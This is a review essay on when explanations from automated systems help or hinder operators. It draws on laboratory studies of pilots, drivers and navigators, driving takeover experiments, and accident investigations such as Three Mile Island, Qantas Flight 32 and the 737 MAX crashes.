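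In a companion experiment where participants had information about both routes, giving them the agent's reason had little effect on complacency, perhaps because they could judge the routes for themselves. Those who also saw the age of the report performed worse and decided faster, which Wright and colleagues take as a sign of complacency.

Selkowitz and others found a similar pattern for situation awareness in an experiment with a robotic squad member. People were more aware of the robot's situation when the display showed its reasons and predicted outcomes, but this advantage disappeared when the display also showed how uncertain the predictions were. Across the five studies in Bhaskara's review, the fullest display was not always the best.

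### Army pilots and a panel of workload estimates

The strongest recommendation against continuous transparency comes from a US Army laboratory. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each did four jobs at the same time on a computer screen:

- pressing a button within five seconds when one of four lights came on
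- retuning a radio after hearing their own call sign
- keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick
- pumping fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level

Automation could take over any of these jobs, with a target score of 80 or 85 per cent. The software estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of jobs in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the automation took over a job or offered to. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the job went back to the pilot.

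The experiment had a two-by-two design, and every pilot worked for ten minutes under each of the four conditions. In two conditions, a panel displayed the workload estimate for the past ten seconds and the next five, along with the limits that triggered a change. Pilots could also use the panel to adjust how the automation made its decisions. In the other two, they saw only the switches for each job. The conditions also differed in whether the automation took and returned jobs by itself or suggested a change and let the pilot decide.

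Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised the pilots' workload (p = 0.002) and lowered their understanding of what was going on. They attribute about 35 per cent of the relevant variation in a combined workload score to the panel (η² = 0.35). They advise designers to hide such information by default and show it only in selected phases of a flight or when the pilot asks for it.

The average scores in the report support only part of this. The table keeps the performance scores in their original direction, so higher is better. Comprehension and projection scores range from 0 to 1.

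| Measure | No panel, automatic handover | No panel, pilot decides | Panel, automatic handover | Panel, pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Efficiency at multitasking | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Response to lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

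The pilots' own ratings of workload were practically the same with and without the panel. So were the ratings they gave every 30 seconds during the task. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking and the response to lights differed significantly between the displays. On average, both were better with the panel, although Vogl and colleagues write that it made them worse.

The conflict probably comes from a sign error. For the analysis, Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that a larger number would mean more workload. On that scale, multitasking averages −0.63 without the panel and about −0.80 with it, which means less workload with the panel. Either the table or the written conclusion has the direction wrong. The combined score can't show which, because it is a statistical combination of ten measures and has no direction until someone decides which end means more workload.

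The same problem affects projection, the ability to predict what comes next. Vogl and colleagues write that projection was better without the panel, but the averages they report are 0.29 without it and 0.63 with it. An improvement with the panel would make sense, since it included a short forecast.

The fall in comprehension does match the averages. The panel lowered it from 0.70 to 0.57 when the automation changed jobs by itself, but only from 0.85 to 0.82 when the pilot decided. The researchers measured comprehension by freezing the screen and asking questions such as which jobs had been automated in the last round. Pilots who had flipped the switches themselves would find that easy to remember. The others would have had to notice each change as it happened, and a busy panel on the other side of the screen may have drawn their eyes away.

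Comprehension depended more on who controlled the handover than on the panel. It averaged 0.84 when pilots decided on the handover and 0.64 when the automation did. Pilots who made the decision also spent less time looking at the fuel tanks while the automation was managing them, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust.

The report is therefore good evidence that a continuous display can reduce a busy operator's understanding of recent events, but poor evidence that it increases workload. The panel was also an unusual form of explanation. It gave the reason for a handover, that the pilot's estimated workload was too high, but did not help with the lights, the radio or the fuel. Adjusting the automation's settings added a fifth task for the pilot.

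### Ships, cockpits and nuclear plants

Pilots flying a desktop task are experienced, but the task is unfamiliar to them. A few experiments have tested trained operators on something closer to their own work. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists four, on supervising automated driving, a flight planner, a nuclear power plant and a ship, and concludes that their results generally favour transparency.

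The experiment on ships is the most informative about time. Van de Merwe and others asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations. With more transparency, the navigators had better situation awareness and no more mental workload, but the time they needed to understand the system's decisions was a concern. The 2024 paper cites this experiment when it warns designers to be careful with transparency in urgent decisions. A navigator on the open sea may have many minutes before two ships come close, but in a crowded harbour the extra reading could use up the time needed to turn.

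A nuclear control-room crew mostly supervises the automation (it is "on the loop"), whereas people in the vehicle tasks answer one isolated recommendation after another. Skraaning and Jamieson, who studied nuclear plant control, found it hard to separate transparency from other features of the work. Explaining what one automatic valve is doing doesn't change anyone's job, but making plant-wide automation transparent can change who watches what and how the crew divides its tasks. A change in performance may therefore come from the new working arrangements rather than the explanations.

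### What the reviews pool

Reviewers have tried to find an overall effect of transparency. A 2022 review by van de Merwe and others covers 17 experiments, and in 2023 Sargent and others published a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, these two reviews and one from 2020 show that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. But a meta-analysis by Rajabiyazdi found no reliable average gain in performance.

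These conclusions are compatible. Transparency *can* help if some displays improve operators' decisions, but it helps on average only if the successes outweigh the failures across everything that researchers have called transparency. If showing the reason for a detour improves decisions and showing the age of the report makes them worse, the average effect may be close to zero, even though a designer could learn a great deal from each result.

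Small experiments can also miss a real delay, as the coffee game may have done. Suppose 30 people use both displays, and the difference between each person's two response times has a standard deviation of five seconds. The margin of error for the average difference is about 1.9 seconds either way, so the experiment could find no significant delay even if the true delay were 1.5 seconds. A delay that long hardly matters when planning a search mission, but it takes up over a third of a four-second time budget.

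Pooling many small experiments would narrow the margin of error if their displays and tasks were alike. They differ, so the pooled figure describes a mix of displays and tasks rather than any one system that an operator would use.

### Why the results conflict

The table compares the main experiments. Where researchers tested several displays, it describes the effect of the fuller ones.

| Experiment | What the fuller display added | Decisions | Time | Rated workload |
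|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons, then uncertainty | Better | No increase | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | Reasons, then uncertainty | Better | Longer | No significant increase |
| Loft and colleagues | More transparent advice | No more accurate | No slowing when stakes were high | No change |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Worked-out scores for both vehicles | Better | Shorter | Lower |
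| Wright and colleagues, current route only | A reason, then the age of the report | Better with the reason, worse with its age added | No clear change | No clear change |
| Vogl and colleagues | Workload estimates and limits | Mixed | Not a main measure | No change |

The best explanation is that some displays replace a calculation while others only add reading. The bar charts in the 200-mission experiment saved students arithmetic, and the students became faster. The more transparent adviser in Loft and colleagues' experiment replaced a calculator. Stowers and colleagues' participants became slower when they were shown warnings such as that nobody knows how long a search will take, which saved them no arithmetic.

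The explain-or-not rule depends on the difference between the time an explanation takes and the time it saves. For an operator controlling a tank's valve, the message "overflow in 40 seconds" saves having to divide the space left in the tank by the rate of inflow. "The inflow model was last calibrated in March" takes as long to read but doesn't save the operator any work.

The fit isn't perfect, because Tatasciore and others found no difference in decision time in a 2023 experiment on a vehicle task like the one with 200 missions. No one has varied this feature directly, either. A good test would give one group the raw figures and another group the same facts as a finished result, then compare both with a display that has neither.

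Competing tasks explain less than one might expect about when explanations hinder operators. Tatasciore and others' participants had additional work that the automation didn't help with, and transparency still improved their use of the advice without slowing them down. Wright and colleagues' participants also had other duties, and a short reason helped them. The pilots' lower comprehension is the clearest sign that explanations can hinder people whose attention is divided, but their panel was large and always on, and the researchers didn't test it on pilots with only one task. To isolate the effect of competing tasks, an experiment would have to give the same display to people with one task and people with four.

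Differences in expertise do not explain all the results either. Students became faster with a fuller display, while time remained a concern with experienced navigators. If only beginners needed time to read, one would expect the opposite. The tasks differed too much for this to prove anything about training, and none of these experiments compared novices and experts on the same display.

Much of the remaining variation in results comes from differences in what researchers count as transparency. They have used the word for a reason for a detour, the age of a weather report, a bar chart of fuel consumption and a graph of the pilot's own workload. Wright and colleagues provide especially strong evidence because they kept the task, the agent and the operator's other duties the same. Adding one item to the agent's message improved decisions, but adding a second made them worse. An experimenter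 who compared only the shortest and longest messages could have concluded that reasons don't help.

### Explanations on demand

If some explanations help and others get in the way, a system could let operators choose when to open them. Vogl and colleagues recommend this for flight, but their pilots had the panel either the whole time or not at all, so the recommendation is untested.

On-demand explanations work only if people can tell when they need one. Suppose an explanation would improve one decision in ten, by 50 points each time, and reading it takes away 8 points. Showing it every time gains an average of 5 points per decision and loses 8, for a net loss of 3. Now suppose the operator has to press a button to see the explanation, which raises the loss from each reading to 9 points. If the operator opens it in 60 per cent of the cases where it would help and 10 per cent of the others,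 the average gain is 3 points per decision and the average loss is 1.35, for a net gain of 1.65.

An operator who opened the same number of explanations at random would gain 0.75 but lose 1.35, and so would do better with no explanations at all. The calculation also leaves out the effort of deciding whether to press the button. If that effort came to more than 1.65 per decision, the first operator would also be better off without the button. Deciding does take effort, since people in the smartwatch experiment were no faster when they had to ask for an explanation than when they always saw it.

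Some evidence suggests that people ask at sensible times. The calculator in Loft and colleagues' experiment was an on-demand check that people had to pay for, and they used it more often when a mistake would cost them more. But it is easier to know that a decision is important than to know that the advice is wrong. An operator who sees nothing odd about the closure most needs the second sensor's reading but has no reason to press the button.

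The system could instead determine when its reasons are likely to matter and show them only then. The 200-mission experiment gives little support for using low confidence as the trigger, because the fuller display helped people no more when confidence was low than when it was high. A confident system can also be wrong, as when a broken sensor gives a steady reading. For the valve controller, a disagreement between two sensors may be a better trigger, since it can occur even when the controller's confidence is high, and the explanation can be as short as the two readings.

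## Driving experiments on explanations and taking back control

The person in the driver's seat of an automated car has one of two roles. In a conditionally automated car, they can look away from the road but must resume control when the car asks. In a highly automated car, which handles whole trips under set conditions, they are a passenger and never have to drive. Slow explanations are dangerous only in the first role, because the car needs the driver's help before the time budget runs out. In the second, the car can brake while the passenger is still listening to an explanation, though the message may be annoying or worrying. Experimenters often call both groups drivers, so results from passengers can be mistaken for evidence about takeovers.

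### How many words fit into a takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the car's request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. People speak English at about 150 words a minute, so a voice could say about seven words in that time.

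| Situation | Average takeover time | Words a voice could say |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 2.72 s | 7 |
| High urgency (usually 8 seconds or less to a collision) | 2.25 s | 6 |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s | 8 |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 10 |
| Driver's hands free of devices | 2.54 s | 6 |
| Driver holding a device | 3.61 s | 9 |

A spoken message doesn't necessarily delay the takeover by its full length, because a driver can listen while reaching for the wheel. Reading is harder to combine with driving because it takes the driver's eyes off the road. In the few studies that compared them directly, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after an audible request than after a purely visual one. The meta-analysis doesn't separate spoken requests from tones, so it can't show whether drivers respond more slowly to words than to tones.

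Nearly all these studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds. Test drivers who are watching the road would probably respond faster than someone holding a phone. Averages also don't show that some drivers need far longer than the rest.

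Drivers also need time after taking over to steer around the hazard or stop. Liang and colleagues call this time the buffer. In the experiments they compare, the recommended time budgets leave an average buffer of 6 seconds. Li, Wang and others found that 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below their chosen limit. An average takeover and a 4-second buffer use all but about 0.3 seconds of the common 7-second budget, and that is less time than it takes to say one word. If drivers had to hear a reason before they began to take over, even a two-word reason would use up some of the buffer.

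A longer time budget would allow a longer message, but a driver who gets a request very early, with no hazard in sight, may dismiss it as a false alarm. Stating the reason for the request could be useful in that case.

A fast takeover isn't always a good one, because takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first action, which may come before the driver understands what is wrong. Drivers with a longer time budget tend to take over more slowly but drive better afterwards. An explanation that adds half a second to takeover time could therefore still make the takeover safer, if enough of the budget remains.

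### What the car is doing, or why

Some of the explanations in driving research are only two words long. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested short messages on 64 university students in a simulator. The students drove for about 30 minutes themselves, but the car braked automatically when a collision was imminent, for example when a pedestrian stepped into the road. A voice alert came about a second before the braking. Its content varied between groups:

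- What the car was doing: "Car is braking."
- Why: "Obstacle ahead."
- Both: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

A fourth group heard no message. Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to their own steering.

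The reason helped only when it accompanied a statement of what the car was doing. Students who heard "Obstacle ahead" steered no better than those who heard nothing. The steering result is also fragile. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant difference in only one. Even if the messages had no effect, six independent measures would produce at least one result this strong about 6 per cent of the time.

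Students liked the car better when it gave a reason. They rated how well words such as "intelligent" and "reliable" described it, and the total averaged 24.3 out of 40 with a reason and 21.4 without one.

Koo and colleagues write that the fuller message put students in the worst mood. The students rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they felt, and the researchers say they reversed the scale so that a higher score meant a better mood. Yet the published average is 15.6 for the group supposedly in the worst mood and 11.8 for the group in the best. Most likely, the published averages are from before the reversal, in which case the conclusion is right. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the paper gives a p-value below 0.001 while its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02.

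Koo and colleagues attribute the bad mood to mental overload, but they didn't measure mental load. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) later cites the experiment as showing that the fuller message caused the highest workload, although this was only Koo and colleagues' guess. Timing is another possible cause. The seven words take nearly three seconds to say, so the car was probably braking before the voice reached "obstacle".

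These students were already driving, so the experiment shows how short messages affect someone who shares control with a car, but not how quickly a driver who has been looking at a phone can take over.

### Adding a reason to a takeover request

*Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence on takeover times with and without a reason. In a simulator, 31 young drivers approached an accident on an otherwise empty road, with a time budget of seven seconds. Each driver made four trips. The message began with "An accident ahead" on two trips and omitted this phrase on the other two. The rest of the message was either "slowing down = fewer collisions" or "not slowing down = more collisions".

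Drivers took about 2.5 seconds to take over when they were not given the reason, and 0.88 seconds less when they were (p = 0.02). The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 1.6 seconds, so the true reduction could be trivial or very large.

The comparison has a serious flaw. On the trips without a reason, the experimenter pressed the brake pedal as the message appeared, to imitate a car that slows down by itself. A driver whose car is already braking has less need to brake, and so may take over later. The 0.88-second difference could come from the reason, the experimenter's braking or both.

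The wording also matters, because "An accident ahead" both gives a reason and warns of a danger that drivers know how to respond to. Spoken at a normal pace, the full message would take about three seconds, so many drivers must have acted before it ended. The messages without a reason opened with "Slowing down" or "Not slowing down", which identify no danger. None of the four messages was a plain command such as "Take over", so the experiment can't show whether adding a reason to a command saves time.

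By contrast, in a simulator experiment with 32 drivers and a two-stage warning, drivers reacted more slowly when the second-stage takeover request also named the hazard. The first stage had already alerted them, so the extra information may have given them more to process without making them more ready to act.

To isolate the effect of giving a reason, researchers would have to keep the tone, the command and the car's behaviour the same for every driver, and give a reason to only half of them. The recent takeover experiments have not done this, and mostly compare sounds, vibrations, scents and the number of warning stages.

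In the 2025 experiment, drivers rated how irritated and annoyed each message made them on a scale from 1 to 5. Messages about more collisions scored about half a point higher than messages about fewer collisions, but neither version made drivers significantly faster than the other. The reason made no significant difference to the annoyance ratings.

### Before or after the car acts

A highly automated car doesn't need anyone to take over, so it can explain an action before or after taking it. Koo and others (2016) tested alerts that came before a car's automatic action. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports that these alerts reduced drivers' anxiety and increased their alertness and sense of control.

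Du and colleagues then compared early and late explanations directly. Their 32 participants sat in a simulator and never took over. Each had four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive. On one drive, the car explained each action seven seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another, it explained within a second after acting, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On a third, it gave its reason, waited seven seconds and asked for permission to act. On the fourth, it was silent.

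Participants trusted the car more when it explained its actions in advance than when it explained them afterwards (p = 0.018) or gave no explanation (p = 0.013). When Du and colleagues averaged trust across the early and late explanations, it was no higher than with no explanation. They conclude that an explanation has to come before the action to increase trust.

Part of the difference may come from the events, since each drive had its own set. On the drive with advance explanations, an oversized vehicle blocked the road, while on the drive with late explanations, a truck stopped abruptly. A car that swerves around a suddenly stopped truck may seem less trustworthy however well it explains its actions.

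Anxiety and workload didn't differ significantly between the drives, but there was little of either to reduce. Workload averaged 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, and anxiety averaged 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Du and colleagues suggest that explanations eased anxiety in the 2016 experiment because those drivers were partly in control and could feel the car acting against them.

Asking for permission had no clear advantage. Participants trusted the car less and rated it as less intelligent than when it only announced its plan. Their workload was not significantly higher, although they had to make a decision each time.

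Du and colleagues tested only a seven-second lead, which is more than twice the three seconds favoured in Bairy and Fränzle's model and as long as the whole time budget in many takeover experiments. A car can announce a planned lane change seven seconds ahead, but if the driver must take over within seven seconds, the explanation can't take up all of that time.

### A command first and the reason afterwards

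If a car has no time to explain a takeover beforehand, it can do so afterwards. Körber and others tested this in 2018 by telling drivers the reason only after they had taken over. Du and colleagues report that the drivers felt they understood the system and the reasons for its requests better, but didn't trust the system significantly more. Avetisyan and colleagues report that neither trust nor acceptance fell.

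Du and colleagues see the unchanged trust in Körber's experiment as support for their view that late explanations don't build trust. The two experiments aren't closely comparable, since Körber's drivers had to take over and Du's participants were passengers. Unchanged trust also doesn't count against the design, since a reason such as missing lane markings exposes a weakness of the car.

A reason given after a takeover can help only with later ones, for example if the driver starts watching for faded lane markings. Better understanding makes such a benefit plausible but doesn't prove it, and neither Du and colleagues nor Avetisyan and colleagues mention any improvement in later takeovers.

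To measure such an improvement, researchers need a comparison group that never gets the reasons. In the 2019 meta-analysis, drivers took back control about one second sooner the second time than the first. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily mistake this effect of practice for an effect of the explanation.

Giving the command first makes sense when the driver can't guess the right action from the reason, as with "Camera fault". Saying "Camera fault, take over" instead of "Take over, camera fault" delays the command by about 0.8 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 22 metres in that time.

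"Accident ahead" is different because it tells the driver where to look and suggests braking, so delaying it until after the takeover would withhold information the driver could use at once. In an urgent takeover, it may therefore be best to give a command plus two or three words about any visible danger, and to leave technical causes until the driver has settled into driving. This is an inference from separate experiments, and drivers reacted more slowly to requests that named the hazard, which is evidence against including even those few words.

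The order can be reversed for takeovers that the car can predict. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a request in three stages (information, warning and command) for a car approaching its motorway exit, which it can predict early enough to leave time for all three.

The driver may also know the reason already. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that slows down for a pedestrian. If the driver has seen the pedestrian, the explanation is redundant and may add to their mental load. If not, it could be critical to safety. They propose tracking the driver's gaze and explaining only what the driver has missed. This would reduce unnecessary messages, but a driver can look at a pedestrian without noticing them. The car might then give no explanation when the driver most needed one.

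### When specific explanations expose mistakes

A car that explains its actions in more detail has more chances to be visibly wrong. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this on 39 passengers in a virtual-reality simulator at Oxford, in *A transparency paradox?* Each passenger took three rides of about four minutes. On one, the car gave general explanations, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane", which hid any mistake about what its sensors had detected. On the other two, it gave specific explanations, such as "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane."

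The specific explanations were almost always right on one ride and wrong half the time on the other. The mistakes included calling a car a van or a pedestrian a cyclist, and none affected the driving. During each ride, passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. After each ride, they rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

| Explanations | Wrong explanations | Feeling of safety | Anxiety | Wish to take control | Button presses |
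|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Hidden by the wording | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

Detail alone didn't make passengers anxious. Their anxiety was practically the same as with general explanations when only one specific explanation was wrong, but more than a point higher when half were wrong. One passenger said that a false explanation "made me slightly anxious and likely to want to take over", but still felt safe.

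Passengers wanted to take control significantly more on the ride with many mistakes than on the ride with general explanations. Their wish to take control didn't differ significantly between the two rides with specific explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that more mistakes make people want to take over. Passengers also couldn't take control during the experiment, and someone who says they would like to might still leave a car alone if it is driving well.

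The experiment also had no ride without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made passengers more or less anxious. The 50 per cent error rate was deliberately unrealistic, and the results don't show how many mistakes it takes before anxiety rises.

In written comments, 15 per cent of passengers found the general explanations unintelligible and 13 per cent found them vague. Some wanted to know whether the "traffic sign" was a red or a green light.

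Hiding harmless mistakes may be a reasonable way to spare passengers needless worry, but for drivers who may have to take over, the same mistakes could be an early sign that the sensors are failing. A driver who hears "road user ahead" can't tell that the car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, and so has less reason to watch the road more closely.

Sometimes a car has too little information to give more than a general explanation. Rakotonirainy and colleagues describe systems that estimate an object's danger from its position relative to the car's path, without identifying the object. If such a car brakes for a mattress on a motorway, "Obstacle ahead" is an accurate explanation, though the driver may still wonder what the obstacle is.

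### Levels of detail, text and voice

Avetisyan and colleagues tested how detailed explanations were and how they were delivered in an online experiment with 340 licensed drivers. Participants watched six videos in which an automated car did something unexpected, such as stopping before a pedestrian crossed. One group received no explanations. The others received explanations at one of three levels of detail, either as text alone or as text with a synthetic voice.

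Each level added information to the one before. For the pedestrian, the first level was "Running pedestrian detected", the second added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the third added a 90 per cent risk of hitting the pedestrian. Partway through each video, participants answered three questions about what was happening and what might happen next.

People given any level of explanation answered more questions correctly than people given none, but the three levels didn't differ significantly. In these short videos, a few words about what the car had detected seemed about as useful as a fuller account. Adding a voice improved the answers slightly.

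Trust was highest at the second level. Workload was also higher there than at the first level or with no explanation, mainly among people who only had text. The third level included all of the second level's text and more, but workload was similar to that of the group without explanations, so the amount of text can't fully explain the increase. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people at the second level were working harder to interpret the situation. Each person saw only one level, so differences between the groups could also be a cause.

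The workload scores can't be used to tell whether a voice is more demanding than text. The researchers left out the question about the demands of listening for people who heard no voice, so the averages for voice and text cover different sets of questions.

With text alone, participants were more satisfied with the two shorter levels of explanation than with the longest. At the longest level, they were more satisfied when a voice also read the text. However, participants only had to watch, and someone talking or listening to music in a real car might find the voice more intrusive.

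A takeover request also has to get the driver's attention. *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers' Takeover Performance* compared four kinds of request in a simulator with 18 distracted drivers. A symbol with speech was the easiest to understand but hard to notice. Vibration with speech alerted drivers fastest.

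## Accident records and the design of emergency warnings

Accident investigators have documented emergencies in which operators had far too much to read, and others in which operators lacked the one fact they needed. These operators were under real pressure, which no simulator can fully imitate. But they mostly received alarms rather than explanations, so the accidents are evidence about explanations only by analogy. Accidents also have no comparison group, so investigators can establish that operators received 100 alarms and made a mistake, but not that the same people would have avoided it with ten.

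### Too many alarms

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The President's Commission on the accident found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms, and called the control room "seriously deficient" under accident conditions. A printer logged the alarms, but at one point it was more than two and a half hours behind.

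The operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water because a gauge led them to think the system was too full. They also believed the relief valve had closed, because a panel light showed that the electric power used to open it was off. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

The President's Commission concluded that the control room presented information in a way that could confuse operators, but this conclusion does not measure any resulting delay. The alarms were only part of the problem, since silencing 90 of them would not have corrected the misleading valve light. A message reading "Power to valve off, position unknown" might have, although it takes longer to read than a light.

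Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced an even faster stream of alarms on 24 July 1994. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and the liquid built up for hours. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The system labelled most of them high priority, so the labels did little to help the operators choose which to read first.

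In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the investigation, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) comes closest to blaming the amount of information. HSE lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings because it made the operators' response less effective. The operators were trying to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process.

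An overview screen showing more liquid entering the vessel than leaving it would have worked much like an explanation, because the operators could have suspected the valve without reading the alarms one by one. Adding a reason to every alarm would have made things worse. An eight-word reason takes about two seconds to read, so one person would have needed just over nine of the 11 minutes to read the reasons for all 275 alarms.

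The crew of Qantas Flight 32 also had a long list of messages, but had time to work through it. On 4 November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed what followed in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The first message appeared at 02:01:08 on the Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM), which displays faults and the steps for dealing with them. The crew reached the end of the list at 02:37:31. They later recalled 17 kinds of warning, some of which covered several messages.

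The captain flew the aircraft on autopilot in a holding pattern while the first officer worked through the procedures. Three other pilots were in the cockpit, and one of them went into the cabin to look at the damage. The crew had asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes, but completing all the initial procedures took about 50. They landed safely an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst.

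The crew spent part of that time working out whether to believe the messages. ECAM displayed a fault in the hydraulic system on the right side of the aircraft, although the damage was on the left. The crew checked the engine and hydraulic pages and discussed whether ECAM had failed before deciding to follow it. Airbus later confirmed that every message matched a real condition. ECAM had displayed the fault and the remedy, but not how the fault was connected to the burst engine. If the system had been able to trace that connection, displaying it could have shortened the discussion.

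When the crew reset the computer that measures fuel quantity, ECAM again displayed fuel procedures they had already completed. They took particular care over these because the fuel system was badly damaged, and at one point the fuel page stayed on the screen for eight minutes.

The ATSB judged that the crew had managed the event as a competent team, and did not treat the 50 minutes as a harmful delay. It thought that two pilots on their own might have stayed in the air longer without making the flight less safe. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew had much more time than the reading took, whereas the operators at Milford Haven ran out of time.

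### A system that pilots had not been told about

Missing information can also cause delays. The Boeing 737 MAX had a new function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the airflow was too steep. Flying, an aviation magazine, reports that Boeing left out training on MCAS because it assumed pilots would recognise a malfunction as a familiar fault, runaway trim. Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS either.

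On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated system that relied on the sensor, pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. After a pause while the flaps were out, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered nearly every push, but they didn't use the two switches that would have stopped the system. All 189 people on board died.

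A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. After several nose-down pushes, their captain turned the switches off, turned them back on, saw the problem return and left them off for the rest of the flight. So pilots could find the remedy without knowing about MCAS, but only by trial and error. An explanation such as "Automatic nose-down trim, sensors disagree" could have spared them that search.

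Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing guidance on MCAS among the factors that contributed to the crash. They also found that an alert that should appear when the two sensors disagree had not been working on the aircraft. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but a software mistake left it inactive on most of the fleet. It would have pointed the pilots towards the cause.

Missing information doesn't fully explain the second crash. Nine days after the first, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the switches. When an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had the same kind of fault on 10 March 2019, its crew discussed the switches after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling hard on the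 controls. The switches seem to have been back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

Both crews saw too many signs of the problem's effects without enough information about its cause. The faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of an imminent stall, and set off alerts that the two airspeed readings and the two altitude readings disagreed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined this combination of warnings.

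Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. The pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but the simulator didn't shake the control column or produce the other alerts of a real malfunction. Boeing then assumed that pilots would respond to a real malfunction immediately and correctly. Laboratory studies that test a single explanation have the same weakness when their results are applied to a cockpit with many alerts at once.

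The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including requiring manufacturers to consider all the alerts a fault could set off and developing better ways to test how pilots respond. The recommendation closest to explanation was for diagnostic tools that make the important failure clear and help pilots choose what to do first. The board cited an earlier accident, the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. French investigators found that the crew couldn't quickly tell from the successive messages on their ECAM display that the problem was blocked airspeed probes.

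### Commands first

Designers of emergency systems often leave out the reason for a command, or give it only after the operator has acted. The best-known example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close. A voice first calls "Traffic, traffic", usually 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. If the danger continues, the voice gives a command such as "Climb, climb", usually with 15 to 35 seconds left, and the pilot should begin to respond within five seconds.

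TCAS doesn't explain why climbing is better than descending. Even a simple reason, such as "Aircraft approaching from the left, three hundred feet below", would take nearly four seconds to say. That is most of the time allowed for the response, so an explanation could make a correct decision too late to matter. A pilot who wants to know where the other aircraft is can look at a display, and the first call gives them a chance to check it before the command.

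Operators are less likely to follow an unexplained command when someone else gives them the opposite command. Over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Seven seconds later, the airliner's collision avoidance system (TCAS) told them to climb, but they continued to descend. A cargo jet was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed, and the two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

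The Russian crew might have climbed if they had known that TCAS had commanded the other aircraft to descend. But they would have had to hear this, believe it and act on it in seconds, while the controller was still talking to them. After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots should follow a TCAS command even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The reason is that TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, and pilots can learn this during training, when a long explanation does no harm.

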